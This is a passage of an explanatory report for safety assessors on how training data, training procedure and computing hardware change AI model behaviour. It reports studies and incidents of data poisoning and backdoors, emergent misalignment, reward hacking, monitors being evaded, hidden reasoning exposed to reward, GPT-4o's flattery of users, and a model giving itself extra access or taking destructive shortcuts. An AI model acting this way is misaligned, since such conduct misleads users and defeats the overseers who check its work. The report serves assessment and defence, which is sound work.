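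Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread follows a pattern developers can predict before fine-tuning. They tested twelve combinations of six models and four harmful data sets, using 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each prompt, they measured its distance from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activations. They then fine-tuned the models and had another language model rate their answers for "evilness". Prompts closer to the training data drew answers rated more evil, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. The original models showed almost no such trend (−0.07).

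The form of the data mattered as well as its content. When the same material was written as advice and as code, one form produced 52.5% less misalignment than the other on average.

The correlation probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out the variation between individual prompts, and the automatic ratings agreed only moderately with human ones (a correlation of about 0.6). Still, the pattern held in all twelve combinations.

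Li and colleagues disagree with earlier work by Soligo and colleagues on whether misaligned models share an internal signature. If such a signature exists, a monitor could look for it regardless of the fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues found similar signatures in models trained on bad medical advice and bad financial advice (a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical). But the similarity between models trained on bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04 in the same base model. Using the code-trained model's signature to correct the medical model increased misalignment. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that a monitor developed on one kind of fine-tuning data works for another.

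Reviewers can look for harmful content in training data, but in subliminal learning a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that contain no visible trace of it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this with a teacher model's preference for owls. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that a student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers about its favourite animal, up from 8.9%, when tested with the same system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's text) used in training. With no system prompt, the figure was 12.9%. A tester who leaves out the operator's usual instructions could therefore miss the trait almost entirely.

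The same paper found no transmission without LoRA. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) did find it without LoRA in a small Google model, though in most runs it had disappeared by the later stages of training. If a developer avoided LoRA, transmission is therefore less likely but still possible.

### What checking the data can show

Adelard proposes that a safety case justify its data under three principles, adapted from how engineers already justify records of past operation. Relevance means the data suit the intended application. Integrity means they are trustworthy and of high quality, with correct labels, no missing features and protection against tampering. Sufficiency and completeness mean there are enough data to train and test the model, and that they cover the region where it has to work. Adelard accepts that no data set will satisfy all three perfectly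 and recommends more research on how to apply them to AI.

The table turns the principles into questions that an assessor could ask.

| Problem | Relevance | Integrity | Sufficiency and completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | Do the examples come from the equipment and sites where the model will work? | Did every source follow the same labelling rule? | Does every source supply both positive and negative cases, in similar proportions? |
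| Gaps | Do simulated or borrowed events resemble those at the plant? | Did the developers record what they copied or generated? | How many separate events of each dangerous type are there? |
| Contamination | Of little help, since planted material can be on the right subject | Who could add or change examples, including users whose ratings feed a reward? | Of little help, since more clean data may not dilute the poison |
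| Spread | What do the examples teach besides the intended task? | Which model, if any, generated them? | Do the tests cover behaviour outside the task? |

A simple count can answer some of these questions. Tabulating the pneumonia labels by hospital before training would have shown that 34.2% of images were labelled positive at one hospital and 1.2% at another, a large enough gap to raise suspicion. Checking images one at a time would not have revealed this, because each could be a genuine X-ray with a defensible label. The gap would also have been a reason to check the integrity of the labels. Mount Sinai's came from a program that marked an image as positive whenever the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so the labelling rule probably explained part of the difference. But a count works only for features that somebody has recorded, and nobody had recorded the inverted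 colours.

Reading every example works well for small sets, such as a few thousand weld radiographs that two experts could check. For the text used to train a large language model, *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes full screening by experts as impractical and far too expensive. Sampling doesn't help much either. If all the documents in Souly and colleagues' largest standard training set were as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million of them, and a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned documents. It makes more sense to ask who could have added material to the collection, provided that the supplier discloses its sources.

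Automatic screening can cover the whole collection, but it finds only what its designers built it to find. Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Clarke and colleagues found that even a careful check of a suspect batch can miss its effects. When they trained a small language model on 5,000 poisoned examples alone, it showed none of the unwanted behaviour, which was answering in German. When they mixed the same examples with 100,000 clean ones, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time if a cue was present, and never without it. In another experiment, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned behaviour under the cue from 6.7% to 15.7%.

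A person who falls ill after several dinners of oysters and white wine can't tell which was to blame, but could find out by having the wine alone on a few evenings. Clean examples may similarly help a model separate two features that always occur together in the poisoned ones. Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical model based on this idea, but treat it as a hypothesis. Their language experiments used only two small models, mostly with LoRA. Clean data also don't always have this effect. The amount of clean text made little difference to the backdoors Souly and colleagues created, and in some other studies clean data weakened the poison.

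Even so, the result means that a developer has to test a model trained on the final mixture of data, and test again after adding to it, even if every new example is faultless. A developer who receives examples from several suppliers might train a trial model on each batch, find nothing wrong and approve them all. Those tests would provide little evidence of how a model trained on all the batches together would behave.

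Researchers are also looking for ways to connect examples with behaviour more directly. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) investigates whether a model's harmful answers can be traced to the training examples behind them, using the weight changes those examples would produce. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) has a language model judge in advance whether a fine-tuning set will cause emergent misalignment, then uses the forecast to flag individual rows for removal. The distance measure from Li and colleagues could help testers more modestly. For example, before a plant fine-tunes an assistant on old maintenance notes, its engineers could rank the questions operators are likely to ask by their closeness to the notes, and start testing with the closest.

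## Training: how the same data can yield different behaviour

Suppose a supplier trains the weld model twice, using the same radiographs and code. Both models classify 96% of the test images correctly. The plant then buys a new scanner. One model still works well on the new scanner's images, but the other starts to pass cracked welds. An assessor who compares the training sets will find no difference, because the runs differed only in the random numbers that set their starting weights.

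The same data can produce different models depending on training choices such as the starting weights, the loss or reward, the order of the examples and when training stops.

The order of training examples can affect even a model with a single weight. Suppose the weight starts at 0.5, example A has its lowest loss at 0, and example B has its lowest loss at 1. Each training step moves the weight halfway towards the best value for the current example. If A comes first, the weight goes from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.625. If B comes first, it goes to 0.75 and then to 0.375. Smaller steps and many repetitions would shrink this gap. But a large neural network has many sets of weights with almost equally low loss, and a small early difference can lead training to one set instead of another. Adelard warns that the order of the training data alone can significantly affect the resulting model.

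### The same text with a different loss

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, discovered that material meant to teach a model honesty had been teaching it to misbehave. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the company's account. The material consisted of conversations in which the model's side already contained some bad behaviour, which the model was supposed to learn to report.

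When a language model learns from a conversation, developers can decide how much each part of the text counts:

*L* = Σ *mᵢ* · *ℓᵢ*

Here *ℓᵢ* is the loss on part *i* of the text, and *mᵢ* is the weight the developers give that part. To teach only the admission, they would set *m* to 0 for the misdeed and 1 for the admission. A bug set *m* to 1 for everything on the model's side of the conversation, so training also taught the model the misdeed.

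Testers can measure this kind of damage by writing the start of a harmful answer and checking whether the model continues it. The affected model did so about twice as often as Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, at a similar point in training. Fixing the bug largely corrected the behaviour, but Anthropic restarted training from before the faulty stage. A reviewer who read only the conversations could not have found the bug, because the words were the same with or without it.

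### Underspecification

The difference between the two weld models is an example of underspecification, not the result of a mistake of that kind. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data from the same source as the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) identified this as a major reason why models fail in use.

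The problem arises as follows. The developers choose a type of model, which fixes the set *F* of all the functions that its weights could represent. Training then searches *F* for a function *f* with a low average loss on examples from the source *P*:

*R*(*f*) = average of *ℓ*(*f*(*x*), *y*) over examples (*x*, *y*) from *P*

The developers check the result on held-back examples, which also come from *P*. Many functions in *F* have nearly the same low *R*. If training and testing both depend only on *R*, neither can separate these functions, and which one the developers get depends on incidental choices such as the starting weights. On inputs from outside *P*, such as images from a new scanner, the functions may disagree widely. One of them may handle the new scanner well, but the procedure does not favour it.

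D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns: the transmission rate *β* and the number of days *D* for which a person stays infectious. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, so early case counts reveal that difference but neither number separately. Suppose cases grow by about 10% a day. This fits *D* = 2 with *β* = 0.6, and it fits *D* = 20 with *β* = 0.15 equally well. If nearly everyone is susceptible at the start, the share of the population infected at the peak is

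1 − (1 + ln *βD*) / (*βD*)

which is about 1.5% in the first case and 30% in the second. When the researchers fitted the model by computer, the forecast depended on the value of *D* from which the program had started its search.

An underspecified training procedure can produce a different defect each time a network is retrained. By contrast, the shortcuts that Zech and colleagues found in networks trained on chest X-rays would probably have recurred after retraining on the same pool, because recognising the hospital improved any network's performance on that data.

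D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to grade photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. All ten started from the same pre-trained model and used the same photographs, differing only in the random starting point for fine-tuning. The researchers compared the models' scores on the standard test set of 3,712 images with their scores on 287 images from a type of camera that was absent from training. The models' AUCs varied more on the images from the new camera. Scores tend to vary more on a small test set, but after allowing for this, the researchers estimated the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at 0.007.

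They also compared the calibration of two of the models, which is how well a model's scores match the true frequency of disease. The models' calibration was nearly identical on the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one. A clinic that used the same referral threshold for both could therefore miss more patients with one model than the other.

A similar experiment on skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy for one skin type varied between models more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.03). But the researchers tested four skin types, and four tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about 11% of the time.

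They could train more copies of models for everyday photographs and for text, and there the pattern is clearer.

| Models that differ only in random choices | Ordinary test | Test of a specific weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 50 image classifiers (ResNet-50) | Accuracy 75.9%, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated photographs: 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| 30 larger image classifiers (BiT) | Accuracy 86.2%, standard deviation 0.1 points | Low-contrast photographs: 46.2%, standard deviation 1.9 points |
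| 100 language models (BERT) that work out whom a pronoun refers to | Accuracy 96.0% to 96.5% | Correlation between the model's gender associations and the real share of women in each job: 0.26 to 0.51 |

The models in the last row had almost the same accuracy, but some relied on stereotypes about jobs much more than others. For the image classifiers, ordinary test scores also poorly predicted which copies would do best on the damaged photographs.

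These models are small and old by today's standards. The larger image classifiers still showed the effect, so increasing size alone doesn't eliminate it, but we can't infer from these experiments how much two training runs of a current frontier model would differ. Repeating a run of that size to find out would be very expensive.

The weld model's supplier could easily train ten copies with different random starting points and test them all on radiographs from a scanner kept out of the training data. If the scores vary widely, the data and training procedure don't determine how the model will behave on a new scanner, and the supplier needs to add images or constrain the training further. D'Amour and colleagues found signs that suitable constraints need not lower the ordinary test score. Ten similar scores would be encouraging but not conclusive, because changing the starting point explores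 only some of the models that the procedure could produce.

### Overfitting and the decision to stop

Overfitting can be detected with held-back images from the same source, whereas the difference between the two weld models cannot. In the first passes through 2,000 radiographs, a model might learn features that many cracked welds share, and its loss would fall on both training and validation images. Later, it can lower the training loss further only by fitting oddities of single images. The training loss might go from 0.40 to 0.20 to 0.05, while the validation loss goes from 0.42 to 0.28 and then back up to 0.35. Developers would normally keep the weights from the middle stage, where validation loss is lowest, which is called early stopping. They can also add a little noise to the training images, which makes individual oddities harder to memorise.

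Using the validation images to help choose the model is likely to make its score on them too high. The same thing can happen with a test set. Suppose a supplier trains 50 weld models, each with a true accuracy of 90%, tests them all on 1,000 images and delivers the one that scores highest. If the models' errors are independent, that model will score about 92% by luck alone. Errors on shared test images are usually correlated, which reduces this inflation, but an assessor who sees only the highest score can't correct for the inflation without knowing how many models the supplier tried.

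Developers of language models face this problem when they test behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risks from Claude Mythos Preview, the company takes the precaution of not training against its audits or its monitoring of real use. If developers find a problem through either, they build a separate, simple evaluation to test remedies, and take the training data for those remedies from a third source. A later improvement in the audits is then better evidence that behaviour has changed in general, although Anthropic accepts that the audits still influence training indirectly.

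### When the reward differs from the requirement

For reinforcement learning, Adelard wants developers to show that meeting all the requirements maximises the reward, which is hard. Suppose an AI controls the valves in a cooling circuit and earns reward for keeping the temperature steady. It may learn to adjust the valves hundreds of times an hour for a tiny gain in steadiness. The engineers would object to the wear on the valves, but the reward doesn't penalise it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adds that controllers trained by reinforcement learning can be highly effective and still become unstable enough to crash.

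OpenAI met a version of this problem with ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the service, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

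OpenAI produces such an update by taking a pre-trained model, fine-tuning it on examples of ideal answers, and then applying reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals reflect qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights affect the result. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

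This invented example shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, and two new signals each score the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on the signals | Reward for the frank answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main signal 0.8, one new signal 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
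| Main signal 0.6, two new signals 0.2 each | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If a developer tried either new signal alone, the frank answer would still receive more reward, but with both, training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. None of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable test results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

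The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed. Their measures included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal had trained the model to earn good ratings. Users were therefore likely to approve of the answers even if they had not improved.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that there was a problem with the model's behaviour. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company has since promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement.

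The explanation of the cause comes from OpenAI itself and was provisional. It includes no results from training runs with one change removed, so it's uncertain how much each change contributed. For example, OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### Cheating that spreads

Developers often score a model's programming by running tests on its code. The model can then earn full reward by writing code that returns the answers those tests expect, without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. The most obvious risk is that the model will also write such code for customers. It may also misbehave in other ways, much as models do after fine-tuning on insecure code.

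Anthropic has studied this spread by deliberately trying to train misaligned models, in work with its Claude Sonnet 4 models. It produced some, but small changes to its normal training process did not readily lead to misalignment that was coherent or hard to notice. The company has limited confidence that this result holds for Mythos Preview, which is much more capable.

Anthropic's first defence against reward hacking is to look for exploitable tasks before training starts. This check found many faults in time to fix them but missed others. Anthropic also monitors the model's behaviour during training. In a trial of one key component, the monitor detected about 90% of known reward hacks often enough to raise a serious alert. It had trouble with models that did only the part of a task that would be graded, and with one that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepted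 it. When Mythos Preview was given up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning to rewrite detectable examples so that they evaded the monitor, about 40% of the hacks fell below the alert level. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically severe because it does not train models against the monitor.

Another remedy is inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that a particular hack is allowed. A model that cheats with permission should be less likely to learn a general habit of breaking rules. Anthropic treats this method as a backup. It can also interfere with monitoring. In one case, the monitor did not flag a hack because the prompt had permitted it.

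Anthropic did not learn from these checks how the finished model would behave. Monitoring of Mythos Preview's training had shown some reward hacking, but its significance for real use was unclear. Anthropic discovered how far the model might go to get around obstacles, for instance by giving itself more access or taking destructive shortcuts, only after it began using the model internally. The company then added training tasks that penalised such behaviour. It attributes the behaviour mainly to accidental generalisation, though it says reward hacking may have contributed. In September 2026, after its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic said that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

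### Faults that weaken later evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. The reasoning is useful for this only if training has not taught the model to make it look good. If the reward depends on the reasoning, a model may learn to leave out whatever lowers its score and still act the same way.

Anthropic tries to keep its models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), hidden from the programs that calculate rewards. In April 2026 it disclosed that a technical error had exposed the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes (attempts at a task). The error occurred only in computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally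 trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that the error went unnoticed for a long time, and that a separate error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning.

In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had changed how Mythos Preview reasons. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret task without being detected. In cases with long written reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. A more capable model might have scored higher even without the error, so the test could not isolate the error's effect.

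By August, Anthropic had found more leaks. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it estimated that reasoning had been exposed in 5.1% of the episodes used to train Mythos Preview, and in 2.7% for the later Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The 5.1% may not be directly comparable with the earlier 8%, because it counts only episodes that Anthropic trained on. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic now believes the leaks substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview through the model's reasoning, though it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

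The damage can also pass to later models. Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from older ones, and it recognises that old pressures on reasoning can reach new models this way. An assessor who examines only the latest training run could find no leaks and still trust the model's written reasoning too much.

### What a training record should contain

Adelard recommends tracking every version of the data, the algorithm, the training process and the final model, and every change to them. This practice, called configuration control, is meant to make the system reproducible. An assessor also needs these records to understand why the developers ended up with this model and to judge how far to trust its test results.

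| Item in the record | What an assessor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The pre-trained model, and any models whose output served as training data | Whether the model could have inherited a fault |
| The order of the examples and the importance given to each part | Whether training taught what the developers intended |
| Every loss and reward signal, its weight, and the information it could use | Whether a requirement is missing, or whether the model's reasoning affected its reward |
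| Code, settings and random starting points | Whether the developers can repeat the run and measure how much the results vary |
| Training and validation losses, and the reason for stopping | Whether the model is overfitted |
| All the runs tried, and how the developers chose between them | How much of the test score may be luck |
| Tests used during training, and tests kept apart from it | Which results are independent evidence |
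| Saved copies from each stage | Whether the developers can return to a point before a fault |
| Monitoring alerts, testers' doubts and the reasons for release | Which warnings the developers had, and how they responded |

Even with a full record of a training run, developers may not be able to repeat it exactly, since hardware can introduce small numerical differences. If the repeat produces different weights, they have to test the new model from scratch.

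The record should come from the training run itself as well as from the plan for it. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's admission that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data had failed unnoticed for several generations of models. A plan would have listed the filters as present, just as a plan for Mythos Preview would have stated that the reward programs could not see the model's reasoning.

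Developers can catch some of these faults by saving exactly what the reward program received in a random sample of episodes and having someone read it. If 8% of episodes exposed the reasoning, a sample of 50 would have about a 98% chance of including at least one of them. Rarer faults need larger samples. At the 0.2% rate Anthropic estimated for Opus 4.6 in August, a reviewer would have to read about 1,500 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one.

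## Compute provision: how hardware and hosting change what a model does

One machine computes a model's weights during training, and another uses them each time somebody runs the model. Compute affects how fast a system answers and whether it answers at all, and evidence from people who train and serve language models shows that it can also change the answer. Adelard treats compute provision mainly as a matter of hosting and says little about how it alters behaviour, so a reader could reasonably miss this last effect.

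### What a training budget buys

Developers estimate the cost of training a language model with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations again, which brings the total to six. The largest models in the poisoning study by Souly and colleagues had 13 billion weights and trained on 260 billion tokens, so each needed about 2 × 10^22 operations. A thousand processors that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would finish in about 14 hours. (Some laws also use the number of operations to decide which developers have extra duties.)

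With a fixed compute budget, a model with twice as many weights can train on only half as much text. A developer with a tenth of the budget above could keep the 13 billion weights and cut the text to 26 billion tokens. A fact that appeared fifty times in the full text would then appear about five times. The developer could instead keep all the text and train a model with 1.3 billion weights, which would have less capacity to store what the text contains.

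The rule doesn't fit most image models, because the compute they need depends heavily on the number of pixels. Suppose the weld model's developers save money by shrinking radiographs from 4,000 pixels across to 500. A crack that was four pixels wide would then be half a pixel wide, and the model may have little chance of finding it. The budget would have caused what looks like a data problem. A tight budget can also rule out useful checks, such as training ten copies from different starting points to see how much they vary.

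### Hardware errors during training

A faulty processor can return a wrong result without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. The usual causes are manufacturing defects and wear, and some faults appear only when the machine is hot or busy. Large training runs use thousands of processors for weeks, so even rare faults turn up regularly. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report of six interruptions from such errors in 54 days of training, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

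The damage from a flipped bit depends partly on which bit it is. Developers often train with a 16-bit format that has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. Flipping the last digit bit changes a number by less than 1%. Flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides it by a power of two, so a single flip can turn 0.001 into 0.256 or into about 3 × 10^35. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) deliberately flipped bits while training small language models and found that only exponent flips measurably raised the loss. The experiment used far more frequent faults than real hardware produces, so the results show what kinds of damage are possible but not how common they are.

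To study real hardware faults, Ma and colleagues got access to 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's checks. They trained identical models on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, and fixed the order of every operation so that any difference between the models had to come from a hardware error. When they trained models from scratch, the weights grew increasingly different but the loss was almost the same on both kinds of machine, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed the problem.

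The team also fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights to answer multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, the model fine-tuned on the healthy machine answered 90.8% correctly, while the model fine-tuned on one of the faulty machines answered none correctly. The loss on that faulty machine had jumped near the end of fine-tuning, too late for further training to repair the damage. On other machines, the loss jumped earlier and the model recovered.

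Most of the faulty machines did much less harm. Their models were about as accurate as the model trained on healthy hardware, and disagreed with it no more often than did another model trained on healthy hardware with the examples in a different order. A typical silent error therefore seems to act like one more random choice in training, and the remedy, as with underspecification, is to test the finished model on unfamiliar inputs.

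Some errors are hard to spot at first but do lasting damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted different calculations in two small language models. Errors in the step that determines how much each earlier word counts barely moved the loss at first, yet left it furthest from normal at the end of training. Errors in most other parts of the prediction step caused a larger jump that later training repaired. The team performs the vulnerable calculation twice and compares the results, with lighter checks elsewhere, which added between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time. Altenbernd and colleagues look for suspicious weight changes and repeat the last training step when they find one.

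An assessor can ask whether a developer used checks of this kind and how often it tested its machines. Testing machines only before training is not enough, because some of those Ma and colleagues used were healthy at first and began to fail only after use in training.

### How a busy server can change an answer

Hardware that works perfectly can still produce different answers from the same weights, because computers round and the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and so does the next addition. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits but have the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows this in ordinary code,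 where (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0 but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1.

A server usually processes several users' requests together, in a batch whose size depends on how busy the server is. To use the processor efficiently, the software may divide up the additions differently for small and large batches, so the rounding in one person's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same large multiplication a thousand times on one processor and got the same result every time. This is evidence against the once-common explanation that results vary because parallel parts of the processor finish in an unpredictable order.

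Thinking Machines Lab then gave a model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It set the model to always choose the most probable next token, which should have removed all chance from the answers, but it got 80 different answers. They were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), about a different serving system, gives the same explanation and builds on the same fix. The fix slows the model down somewhat. In one of the company's trials, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

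Both birthplaces are correct, and rounding can change the choice only between tokens that were already almost equally probable. The weld model is similarly sensitive near its threshold. If the plant flags every weld that scores 0.5 or more, a rise from 0.4999 to 0.5001 gets a weld flagged, but an equally small rise near 0.9 makes no difference. Testers can count how many radiographs score that close to the threshold.

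Rounding can do more damage in reinforcement learning, where developers often generate the model's attempts with serving software and update its weights with different software. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for the mismatch between the two programs. Training ran smoothly with a correction, or when both programs did exactly the same arithmetic.

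### Reduced precision

Operators can save memory by quantising a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values, so 0.234 might become 0.2. The copy takes up about a quarter of the space of a 16-bit original. A nuclear site that wants to keep plant data on its own computers has good reason to choose one, but the developer may have tested only the original for safety.

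Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, text quality improved or fell by no more than two points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by between 12 and 68 percentage points. In the worst case, a 4-bit copy of a small Llama model scored 8.5 points higher on quality but refused 68 percentage points fewer harmful requests. An operator who checked only quality would probably have approved it. Formats with five or more bits changed refusals by less than three points, as judged by another language model.

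Quantization can similarly weaken a model's safety in medical use with little loss of ability. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, tested five models with 7 to 8 billion weights. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered 58.9% of questions from a US medical exam correctly, compared with 59.6% for the original, but its refusals of harmful medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7%. The 8-bit copies changed little, but the paper's description of them as universally safe is too strong. Qwen2.5-7B's score on emergency cases fell by 9.4% at 8 bits. The drop may be chance, since there were only 19 such cases, but that is also too few to establish safety.

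Some rounding methods, including the one Twagirayezu and Mitra used, use a small set of text samples to determine how to round the weights. When they replaced 128 samples of general text with 128 medical exam questions, the accuracy of a 4-bit Llama model on that exam fell from 53.1% to 26.9%, barely better than guessing among four options. An assessor should ask which samples the supplier used.

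Earlier studies disagreed about the direction of the effect. Twagirayezu and Mitra cite two from 2025, by Chen and colleagues and by Kharinaev and colleagues, in which quantisation weakened safety. Kharinaev and colleagues tested 66 quantised versions of four models and found no method that was consistently best. Other studies found little change, or more refusals. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, offers an explanation based on three small chat models. At 4 bits, one model complied with 34.8% of prompts designed to get round its refusals, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. A second model became more likely to continue a harmful answer when Kaya supplied the opening words.

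Kaya then replaced the real rounding errors with shuffled or random errors of the same size, and the average effect was close to zero. Reversing the real errors reversed the change in behaviour. The effect therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding, which differs from copy to copy. Another 4-bit format left both models' behaviour unchanged. Neither the number of bits nor a general quality score predicts how behaviour will change, so testers have to compare each copy with its original. They should compare rates over many prompts, because even 8-bit copies changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of individual prompts without significantly changing the overall rate.

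An operator can also reduce precision without changing the weights. While a language model writes an answer, the server stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. Storing these results with fewer bits lets one server handle more or longer conversations. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports how many of 320 harmful requests models refused at full precision but answered when these results were stored with fewer bits.

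| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.9% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4% | 5.3% | 12.0% | 72.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.1% | 20.2% | 24.6% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3.0% | 13.3% | 56.6% | 86.7% |

These figures count only changes from refusing to answering. At 3 bits, the Llama model answered 12% of the requests it had previously refused, but it also refused many that it had previously answered, and its overall refusal rate rose from 65.3% to 76.6%. Even so, Gemma's collapse between 3 and 2 bits shows that reductions can seem harmless until one more bit is removed. An assessor who compared the weights with the developer's original file would find no difference.

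All these models are small compared with today's leading ones, which may react differently. Testing one kind of behaviour is also not enough, because *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that following instructions, refusing harmful requests and going along with deception changed independently as precision fell. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues on models that an attacker has designed to behave well at full precision and badly after quantisation, so safety tests on the full-precision model would not reveal the attack.

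### Three faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models, rather than to the weights. Those systems use Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

The first fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model started going to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers sent more of them to these servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period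 had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of misrouted requests was much smaller on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

The second fault came from a configuration error on TPU servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

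The third fault affected how the software picks each token from the most probable candidates. On TPUs, some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes left out of the candidates. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In late August 2025 it deployed what it believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second error. A fast, approximate method of finding the top candidates sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the error appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It did not publish the share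 of requests that the second or third fault affected.

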